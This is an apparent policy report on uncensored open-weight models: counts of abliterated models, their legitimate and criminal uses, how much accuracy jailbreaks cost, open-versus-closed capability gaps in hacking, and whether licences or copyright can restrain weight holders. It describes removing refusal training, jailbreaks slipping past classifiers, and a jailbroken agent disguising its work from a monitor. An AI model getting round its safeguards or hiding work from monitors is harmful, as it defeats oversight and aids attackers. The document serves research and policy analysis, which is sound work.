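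*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a wider definition that covers any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had refusal training. Its list of 11,598 models includes the original Mistral 7B, which had over 19 million downloads, though nobody had altered it to remove safeguards. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) counted the models on Hugging Face that carried the word "abliterated".

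| Date of count | Source | What the source counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NPR, via WYSU | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| Published August 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some never trained to refuse | 11,598 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Repositories matching keywords, including compressed copies | 8,608 |
| Early March 2026 | 10a Labs | Original uncensored models only | 3,471 |
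| Early March 2026 | 10a Labs | Originals, compressed copies, blends and training data | 12,360 |
| May 2026 | NPR, via WYSU | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |
| September 2026 | Guézennec | Models carrying the word "abliterated" | 8,159 |

Keyword counts miss altered models with ordinary names and can include unaltered ones. Sokhansanj, for example, included "roleplay" among the search terms and kept unclear cases in the collection. Tags depend on what uploaders choose to write. Models also disappear. After 10a Labs counted 936 compressed copies on one Hugging Face account, the account vanished. None of these figures include private copies.

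The rate of new releases is a better measure of growth. 10a Labs found about 89 new original models a month from January 2024 to October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The jump coincided with the release of a tool that automates abliteration, which accounted for over half of the new originals in early 2026. Sokhansanj had seen growth slow in the summer of 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new models to alter, but automation evidently more than made up for any such shortage.

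Other people then publish compressed copies of the altered models. One account's 192 altered models became roughly 1,800 compressed copies this way, and three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Only 24% of the people who altered models also repackaged them, so the work is mostly split between two groups that don't appear to coordinate.

An increase in uncensored models doesn't necessarily mean they are used more. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications built on these models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool appeared, and 10a Labs attributes it to easier installation through Ollama. Ollama is mentioned in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face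 are mentioned in 14%.

That may also explain an apparent conflict with Sokhansanj, who found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. Hugging Face's figures wouldn't include copies that people got through Ollama. Sokhansanj also had to infer compression from labels and counted unlabelled models as uncompressed.

### Why people make and use them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls refusal training "censorship". He told NPR that AI is a way of finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent.

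Other reasons are more practical, including security research, police simulations and, according to Schwartz, catching criminals. Guézennec, who runs a small web studio in France, uses an uncensored model for teaching. He asks it and Claude the same question to show his students what safety training does. Some people want fiction or role play, much of it sexual, that ordinary models decline to write.

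Criminal courts are a good example of a legitimate need for models with safeguards removed. A model that summarises evidence of a violent crime has to repeat unpleasant details, and leaving them out or softening them gives the court a misleading record. In one study, abliteration reduced such softening from 12.3% of a model's summaries to 3.7%. But it also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests in a standard test from 14.5% to 55.5%.

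The evidence of harmful use is substantial but uneven. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that used uncensored models to offer services including sexual role play, malicious code and help with hacking. Some of the sexual material involved children. They also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. On Hugging Face, Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 whose makers advertised it for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. That claim is partly marketing, but it makes the intended use fairly clear.

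NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. NPR does not indicate that the answers were accurate or that an attack followed. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide, because some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to violent plans and could encourage an isolated person to go further.

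10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so one that summarises documents would count as ambiguous. The 25% is a share of published applications, many of which may have few users, so it is weak evidence of what people ask an uncensored model in private.

Weidmann's comparison with a search engine is reasonable for a small model that repeats what is already online, but less so for one like GLM-5.3, which can find a description of an exploit and also write one. His argument about power is harder to dismiss, since governments and AI companies can use models without the usual restrictions while the public can't. But publishing an unrestricted model gives it to criminals too. Even Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit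 torn".

Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce the demand by letting communities or individuals adjust a model to their own values. A court could then get accurate summaries of violent cases without also getting a model that writes phishing emails. That would meet many of the practical needs but probably wouldn't resolve Weidmann's objection, because developers would still decide how much could be adjusted.

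## What does bypassing a hosted model offer that an uncensored model does not?

Someone who wants help that hosted models refuse can try to jailbreak one or use an uncensored model. An uncensored model rarely refuses, and nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy, so jailbreaking a hosted model is worth the effort only if that model is clearly better and stays better after the jailbreak.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

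Researchers usually measure in months how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. They take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

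Estimates for cybersecurity vary more. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers its August successor, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's other estimates.

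| Field | Date of estimate | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | UK AISI |
| Cyber (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| Cyber (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

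The two cyber estimates from 2026 come from different tests, so they don't show that open-weight models are falling further behind. Even for a single model, the gap depends on the test. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance, and Mythos Preview was only about four months older.

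A test by the security company Irregular suggests a longer delay between closed and open-weight models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model, but it had seen closed models begin the same progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap with a single number because it hides which abilities a model has.

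A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. The next month, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took full control of the target program for none of 41 software flaws, while the strongest closed models did so for about 20 on average. In an attack on a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, although it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

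The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. Someone who jailbreaks the public version may get less than that, so the practical gap is probably smaller than the gap in these scores.

High scores on tests of finding known flaws can overstate a model's ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one such test, ahead of Fable 5. But when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code. Such tests therefore partly measure memory, which helps less with software the model has never seen.

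None of these figures measures the gap in biology. UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and Epoch's list has no biology estimate. The US testing body CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks. If open-weight models catch up in biology about as quickly as they do overall, the best of them have reached that level by now, but this is a guess based on general ability.

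### Does a jailbreak make the answers worse?

A jailbroken model can answer a forbidden question and get it wrong. Researchers call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

For example, a model that normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken pays a tax of 25%.

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse maths or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own refusals by rewording school maths problems to involve things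 like bombs or drug trafficking. They kept only the problems that Claude could still solve when they were reworded to be about unicorns or magic potions.

The attack that reduced accuracy most used a second language model to keep rewriting the request until the first one answered. Under this attack, a Llama model with 70 billion weights lost 91% of its accuracy on school maths (the paper's abstract says 92%), falling from 94% of problems right to about 8%. Other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. On Claude the largest loss was 26%, even though some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy, which is another reason to be careful with success rates.

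Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, and 19 disguise the text in some code. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, allowed to think as long as it could, lost 7.7%.

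| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (planning work with DNA) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

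Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from one test, CloningScenarios. Without it, the average loss falls from 7.7% to about 3.5%. The normal scores on that test are all multiples of 1/33, so it apparently has only 33 questions, which makes the size of the loss uncertain.

Scores tended to fall more on tests that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues suspect that handling a complicated jailbreak uses up some of the effort the model needs for the problem itself, but they didn't test this. Five sets of questions are also too few to be sure of the pattern.

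Losses were also larger in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent on biology tasks, with nine jailbreaks cutting its score by 40% on average. The researchers wanted the agent to disguise its work throughout so that a monitor wouldn't spot it, but it did so only part of the time. The 40% therefore doesn't show what a skilled attacker could achieve, but it suggests that a jailbreak that works well for single questions may work badly for long projects, where the most capable models have their largest lead.

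More elaborate disguises generally reduce accuracy more. Some complex ones got past Anthropic's classifier on more than half of a set of harmful prompts, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. However, the strongest automated attack in the study lowered Opus 4.6's score at maximum effort by only about 2%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The figures differ partly because the 91% is the worst result for any attack, while the 7.7% is an average over 28 attacks. The 2025 maths problems also required a number as the answer, so a model that reasoned badly could score almost zero. The 2026 tests were multiple-choice, so guessing among four options would score about 25%.

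The attacks also differed. Nikolić and colleagues saw the largest losses when another model rewrote the question, which can garble it even if that model is told to preserve its substance. Zhu and colleagues used jailbreaks that put the original question into a fixed template. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

The models' ability probably explains much of the rest. Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and in the transcripts the researchers checked, models that decoded the question were much more likely to answer it correctly. This seems to conflict with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that bigger models didn't lose less accuracy when jailbroken. But their two largest Llama models scored 93.9% and 95.1% on the maths problems in normal use, so they differed little in ability, which would make an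 effect hard to detect.

The 2026 figures are the better guide to current models, but they cover only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The company had no obvious reason to want this result, since it undermines an argument that providers could use to play down jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

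Removing refusals from a downloaded model usually lowers its test scores by a few points or less, and the fine-tuning attack in the 2025 study also left the model's ability largely intact. So neither method now makes a strong model's answers to single questions much worse, and the choice between them depends more on how good the original models are and how they differ in practice.

### Cost, hardware and the risk of being identified

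Open-weight models are usually cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. These differences matter less to someone using a stolen account.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.3 uses a base model with 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Even at 4 bits per weight, that takes about 350 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

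An "uncensored model" can be either a small model that runs privately on the user's own machine or a model near the frontier, which most people could run only on rented servers or through a company that hosts it.

| | Jailbroken hosted model | Large open-weight model on rented hardware | Small uncensored model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Highest, minus whatever the jailbreak costs | About 4 months behind overall, 6–7 in cyber | Up to a year behind, by a 2025 estimate |
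| Cost | Subscription or usage fees | Usage fees, often lower, or server rental | Electricity, once the user has a computer |
| Hardware | Any device | Hundreds of gigabytes of memory | A good home computer |
| Skill | Finding or copying a jailbreak that still works | Managing servers, or none if a company hosts the model | Installing a program and downloading a file |
| Reliability | Ends when the provider repairs the safeguard or closes the account | The file lasts, but the rental can end | Lasts as long as the file |
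| Who could identify the user | The provider, from messages, account and payment | The rental company, from payment and connection records | No provider sees the requests |

Criminals may care more about privacy than about avoiding refusals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds criminal groups back, so they would gain most from a private AI agent that helps with many parts of an operation. On a hosted service, the long series of requests would give the provider many chances to notice the operation. A private model hides only the planning, though. An intrusion still leaves traces on the victim's network, and extortionists still have to collect the ransom.

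For hacking, an attacker may not need an altered model. Irregular used GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied when the testers tried again. For requests that GLM-5.3 does refuse, Vonk puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

### What criminals have chosen

The hackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, some through stolen accounts, even though thousands of uncensored models were available for free. This may be partly because coding tools such as Claude Code come ready to use. The logs also cover few users of self-hosted models, for reasons already given.

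People who sell AI services use both hosted and uncensored models. Storm-2139, the group that Microsoft sued, used stolen keys to access hosted models and resold that access. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 malicious services that identified eight models behind them, including uncensored ones. In their own search of seven directories of AI tools, they identified 543 models behind 188 web applications and confirmed that 173 of the models, about a third, were uncensored. One of the services reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

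Sexual role play was a common use of the uncensored models, and it doesn't need a frontier model. A business that depends on it also has good reason to avoid a provider that could cut off its access overnight. Someone looking for new flaws in a browser gains more from a more capable model and can tolerate losing an account occasionally. This would explain why the role-play services and the Talos hackers chose differently, though underground forums also recommend uncensored models for hacking and writing malicious code. Some state-backed groups switched from one kind to the other after providers banned them, so enforcement also affects the choice.

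### How much risk does a bypass add?

A jailbreak of a hosted model adds little danger if a free model gives the same help, but it can add a great deal if the hosted model is far more capable. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that unlocks nothing new.

The jailbreak tax belongs in this comparison. Let *H* be the hosted model's ability, *t* the tax, and *O* the ability of the best uncensored alternative. A bypass gives an attacker something extra only if:

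H × (1 − t) > O

On the general index scores from June, *H* is 60 for Fable 5 and *O* is 51 for GLM-5.2, assuming that removing GLM-5.2's refusals doesn't lower its score. The two models would be equal at a tax of 15%. At a tax of 7.7%, the jailbroken Fable 5 would still be ahead with about 55, but at the 40% from the agent test it would fall to 36, making GLM-5.2 the better choice. Losses on biology questions don't really carry over to a general index, so these numbers only illustrate how the same hosted model could be worth jailbreaking for single questions but not for a long project.

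What a bypass offers also changes with each release. In June, according to MLex, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute expected open models to match Mythos in cybersecurity within months. Vonk describes a test of completely taking over open-source programs, on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Mythos Preview scored 6%, so in the spring a bypass of it would have unlocked something that no free model offered. GLM-5.3 scored 4%, so once Z.ai had published its weights, the same bypass would have added much less on this test.

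Anyone can use this argument to excuse their own model. A company that hosts a model can point to open-weight models that give the same help, and a company that publishes weights can point to jailbreaks of hosted models. Each can truthfully say it adds little to what is already available, even as the total amount of dangerous help keeps growing. The comparison helps developers decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not whether the overall risk is acceptable.

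As attacks require less skill, the model's own ability matters more, because an expert can correct a weaker model's mistakes but a beginner depends on what the model can do alone. Axios reports that novices in the Talos logs struggled to get beyond building their tools, while experienced hackers used AI to automate the search for unknown flaws. Agents like GLM-5.3 could help novices get further. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

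In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch's researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. None of the companies that hosted the model for them, including Z.ai, blocked the work. However, the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, and about as much again on Chrome without success. A beginner who had to prepare all this alone would find it much harder than the $1,000 figure suggests, although anyone who obtained a finished setup could skip that work.

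Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports researcher Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran in private.

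### Copying a hosted model by asking it questions

The gap may stay small partly because developers copy each other's models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's model can pick up much of the stronger model's ability without anyone stealing the weights.

Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. Nobody has proved the claim, and similar test results alone wouldn't prove it. If it is true, refusal training on the hosted models would have done little to prevent the copying, because most of the questions useful for copying them would have been ordinary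 ones about code or maths. The developer of the copy could then publish it without the account checks and classifiers that surrounded the originals.

### What a few months are worth

People who accept these figures still disagree about what to do. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, mainly by improving their own security and that of companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that open models also strengthen defenders, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

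UK AISI treats the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But users aren't protected until they receive the fixes, and GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox by reading fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Although Mozilla now ships updates every week, the model's fastest attack took 12 hours.

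## Can a provider enforce a licence or use policy against someone who has the weights?

A developer can't close the account of someone who runs its model on their own hardware, so it has to rely on the licence. But the licences of many leading models don't forbid any particular use, so the developer has no use restriction to enforce.

### What the licences forbid

Some developers release their models under permissive software licences. The MIT License lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material if they keep the copyright and permission notices. Apache 2.0 gives similar rights and adds terms on patents. Stripping the refusals from a model or writing malware with it doesn't breach either licence, though it may be a crime. Apache's copyright permission is also "irrevocable", so a developer who regrets a release can't simply withdraw that permission from people who have kept to the terms.

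Other companies write their own licences and attach a use policy. Meta's policy for Llama 4 bans impersonating people without their consent and producing fake reviews, among other things. Meta went further with Llama 3.2, telling users not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A person who removes the model's refusals probably breaches that clause even if they never use the modified model.

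Licences like Llama's are also meant to bind people who get the model from someone else. Under the Llama 2 licence from Meta (2023), anyone who shares the model "shall provide a copy of this Agreement to such third party". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires people who share copies to include a notice of the licence. If they use Llama to build or improve another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, notes that Meta can end the Llama 3 licence for any breach. The user must then delete the model immediately, and the agreement doesn't specify a period for fixing the breach.

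"Responsible AI" licences put a fairly standard list of forbidden conduct into the licence itself. The research groups BigScience and BigCode used them for the language model BLOOM and the coding model StarCoder 2. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, has similar rules, including a ban on spreading false information to harm others.

IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a commercial guide for businesses, compares the licences of eight leading developers. The table covers seven of them and omits NVIDIA, which uses different terms for different releases.

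| Model | Licence | List of forbidden uses? | Main commercial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | No | None |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | MIT | No | None |
| Mistral 3 | Apache 2.0 | No | None |
| MiniMax-M2 | Modified MIT | None described | Large businesses must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Moonshot's own | None described | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement above $20 million in yearly revenue |
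| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Yes | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release need a separate licence |
| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | Tencent's own | Yes | Companies with over 100 million monthly users at its release need a separate licence |

The guide describes a use policy for only two of the eight developers, Meta and Tencent. Its comparison doesn't cover GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that caused much concern about hacking, and licences can change between releases.

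Several developers have relaxed their terms. Z.ai's predecessor project required commercial users of an earlier GLM model to register, and Alibaba required very large companies to ask permission to use its biggest Qwen2.5 model. Neither rule applies to the newer models in the table. Moonshot tightened its terms with Kimi K3, but the new condition protects the company's income against rival hosting businesses and doesn't address ransomware.

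### What a developer would have to prove

If someone uses a model to write phishing emails, which the model's licence forbids, the developer's obvious claim is breach of contract. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) concluded that such a claim would face "an uphill battle" in the United States.

The developer must first show that there was a contract. US courts usually enforce terms that a person had to accept by clicking a button. They generally don't enforce terms that are only posted on a website, and cases between these two are less predictable. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official pages has to click to accept the licence. But people regularly repost models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never have seen a licence.

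The developer also has to show that the person who misused the model agreed to the terms. The only record may be an email address and a click, which might not lead to a real name. If a company accepted the licence and one of its customers misused the model, the developer may have a contract with the company but not with the customer.

The developer must then prove the breach. A phishing email can look exactly like a legitimate one, and the developer has no logs of what happened on somebody else's computer. If the suspect runs a public service, the developer may first need to establish which model it uses, which is itself a technical problem. Breaches of a ban on removing safeguards are much easier to prove, because people who publish uncensored models usually advertise what they have done.

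In the United States, federal copyright law can also block enforcement, because it overrides, or "preempts", some state-law claims that would give a company the equivalent of copyright. Appeals courts disagree about how this applies to contracts, so the same licence could be enforceable in Chicago but not in New York. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, decided that an ordinary contract generally survives because it restricts only the people who agreed to it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is more willing to reject such claims. Since the lyrics site Genius didn't own the lyrics it transcribed, the court rejected its claim that Google had copied the transcriptions in breach of its terms.

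Henderson and Lemley think a ban on harmful use is more likely to survive in court than a ban on building a competing model. A rule against malicious code protects public safety, whereas a rule against competitors looks much more like an attempt to control copying. Unfortunately, companies have more to gain from suing competitors than from suing people who use a model to cause harm.

The developer must also explain what it lost. The victims of a phishing campaign lose money, but the developer usually has no loss to point to unless it can show that the campaign damaged its reputation. Henderson and Lemley say it isn't obvious what remedies a company could seek. A court order to stop using the model might be the most realistic one, though it would be hard to check whether someone had obeyed it at home.

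Finally, the developer needs a court with power over the defendant. A contract can name a court in advance, but that clause doesn't bind people who never accepted the contract. Even a developer that wins has to collect the money or enforce the order wherever the defendant lives. The defendants Microsoft named in its Storm-2139 case, for example, were spread across Europe and Asia.

### Does copyright cover model weights?

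Copyright would let a developer act against someone without proving that they agreed to a licence. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If copyright covers a file of weights, everyone who copies it needs permission, including someone who got it from a stranger. If it doesn't, the licence binds only the people who accepted it, and anyone else can usually copy the file freely.

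Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights, partly because US law requires a human author. People choose a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the person giving the instructions the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same.

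Their other reason is that copyright protects expression but not methods of operation. A novelist can describe the same scene in many ways, whereas a weight is a number in a calculation and must stay close to its current value for the model to work.

The best argument that copyright protects weights is probably that ordinary software also ends up as a long string of numbers that people can't read, and US courts have protected software in that form since the 1980s. Someone who downloads a model also copies the entire file, not just an idea from it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. That seems to describe correctly how models are made, but a judge might still give the people who designed the training more credit for the weights.

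A developer could instead argue that the weights are a protected collection of its training data. This would be awkward for an AI company to argue in court, because authors who sue these companies claim that the models contain copies of their work, and the companies deny it.

The software that comes with a model is more likely to qualify for copyright, but that gives the developer little control. Many other programs can load the same weights, so a user can avoid the developer's code.

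No court had settled whether copyright covers model weights when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and they wanted a test case. In the meantime, many organisations take a calculated risk and assume that it does, according to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* also calls ordinary copyright a poor fit, but suggests using the EU's database right instead. This protects a collection of data for 15 years if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The right would apply even to people who had never agreed to a contract, and it could cover a fine-tuned version that still contained a substantial part of the original.

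The EU's top court counts only money spent on finding and organising existing data, not money spent on creating it, and training a model looks a lot like creating new data. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that training organises information that was already in the training data, which is ingenious but not very convincing. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it wouldn't help Meta or Tencent. The French company Mistral could benefit, but the licence for its Mistral 3 models doesn't forbid any use.

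### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright covers weights, breaking the licence won't always infringe copyright. Some licence terms are conditions, which limit the permission to copy. A person who ignores a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. Other terms are only promises, which US lawyers call covenants. Breaking one leads at most to a contract claim, with the difficulties just described.

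*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading case in favour of licensors. A company had reused free model railway software without giving the credit that the licence required, and the Federal Circuit held that the licence terms were conditions the owner could enforce through copyright. In *Sun Microsystems v. Microsoft* (1999), an earlier dispute over Microsoft's use of Java, the Ninth Circuit held that Sun had to show that the disputed terms were limits on the licence, rather than separate contractual promises, before it could rely on copyright.

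*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is less helpful to AI developers. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, banned players from using bots. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Players who used bots had broken a promise about how to play the game but hadn't infringed Blizzard's copyright.

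By the same reasoning, Llama's rule that people must include the licence when they share the model looks like a condition, because it concerns distribution, whereas a ban on phishing looks more like a promise, because it concerns what people do with a copy they already have. A developer might therefore have a stronger copyright case against someone who reposts a model without the licence than against someone who uses it for fraud.

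The termination clause could partly close this gap. Once a developer ends somebody's licence, that person has no permission to make further copies, whatever the original breach was. But the developer has to know whose licence to end, and the argument still fails if copyright doesn't cover weights.

Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks don't easily solve these problems. US copyright law bans bypassing certain technical protections, but the Copyright Office has taken the view that the ban doesn't cover bypassing a model's guardrails or fine-tuning the model in a way that avoids them. The main federal hacking law punishes people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them. Some scholars think it might apply to defeating a model's refusals, but Henderson and Lemley call that a stretch because the developer has already handed over the entire model.

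### Following one model from hand to hand

Suppose a developer publishes a model under a licence like Llama's and makes everyone click to accept it. Priya downloads the model, removes its refusals and publishes the result on a model hub. Tom, who has never visited the developer's page, compresses Priya's version and reposts it without the licence. An anonymous user downloads Tom's file and writes phishing emails with it. Having different people at each stage is realistic, since 10a Labs found that most people who alter models don't also repackage them.

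| Person | Does the licence bind them? | What if copyright covers the weights? | Can the developer find them? | What could a court order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes, she clicked to accept it | Once her licence ends, further copying may infringe | Probably, through her account on the hub | Removal and deletion of her copies, perhaps damages |
| Tom | Doubtful, since he accepted nothing | He needs permission to copy and share the model | Perhaps, through his account | With copyright, removal and damages. Without it, probably nothing |
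| Anonymous user | Almost certainly not | Downloading the file may infringe | Usually not | Very little until somebody identifies the user |

Priya is the easiest target. She agreed to the terms, her model's description may well amount to an admission, and the hub has her account details. If she used a false name, the developer could sue an unnamed defendant, as Microsoft did, and ask the court to make the hub disclose what it knows about her. But Priya may be a security researcher who has never harmed anyone, and an order against her wouldn't remove the copies others have already made.

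Tom's position depends much more on copyright. Priya should have given him the licence when she shared the model, but receiving it wouldn't prove that he agreed to it. If she left it out, he had no terms to accept. The developer could still hold Priya responsible for that, but doing so would do little to get Tom's version taken down.

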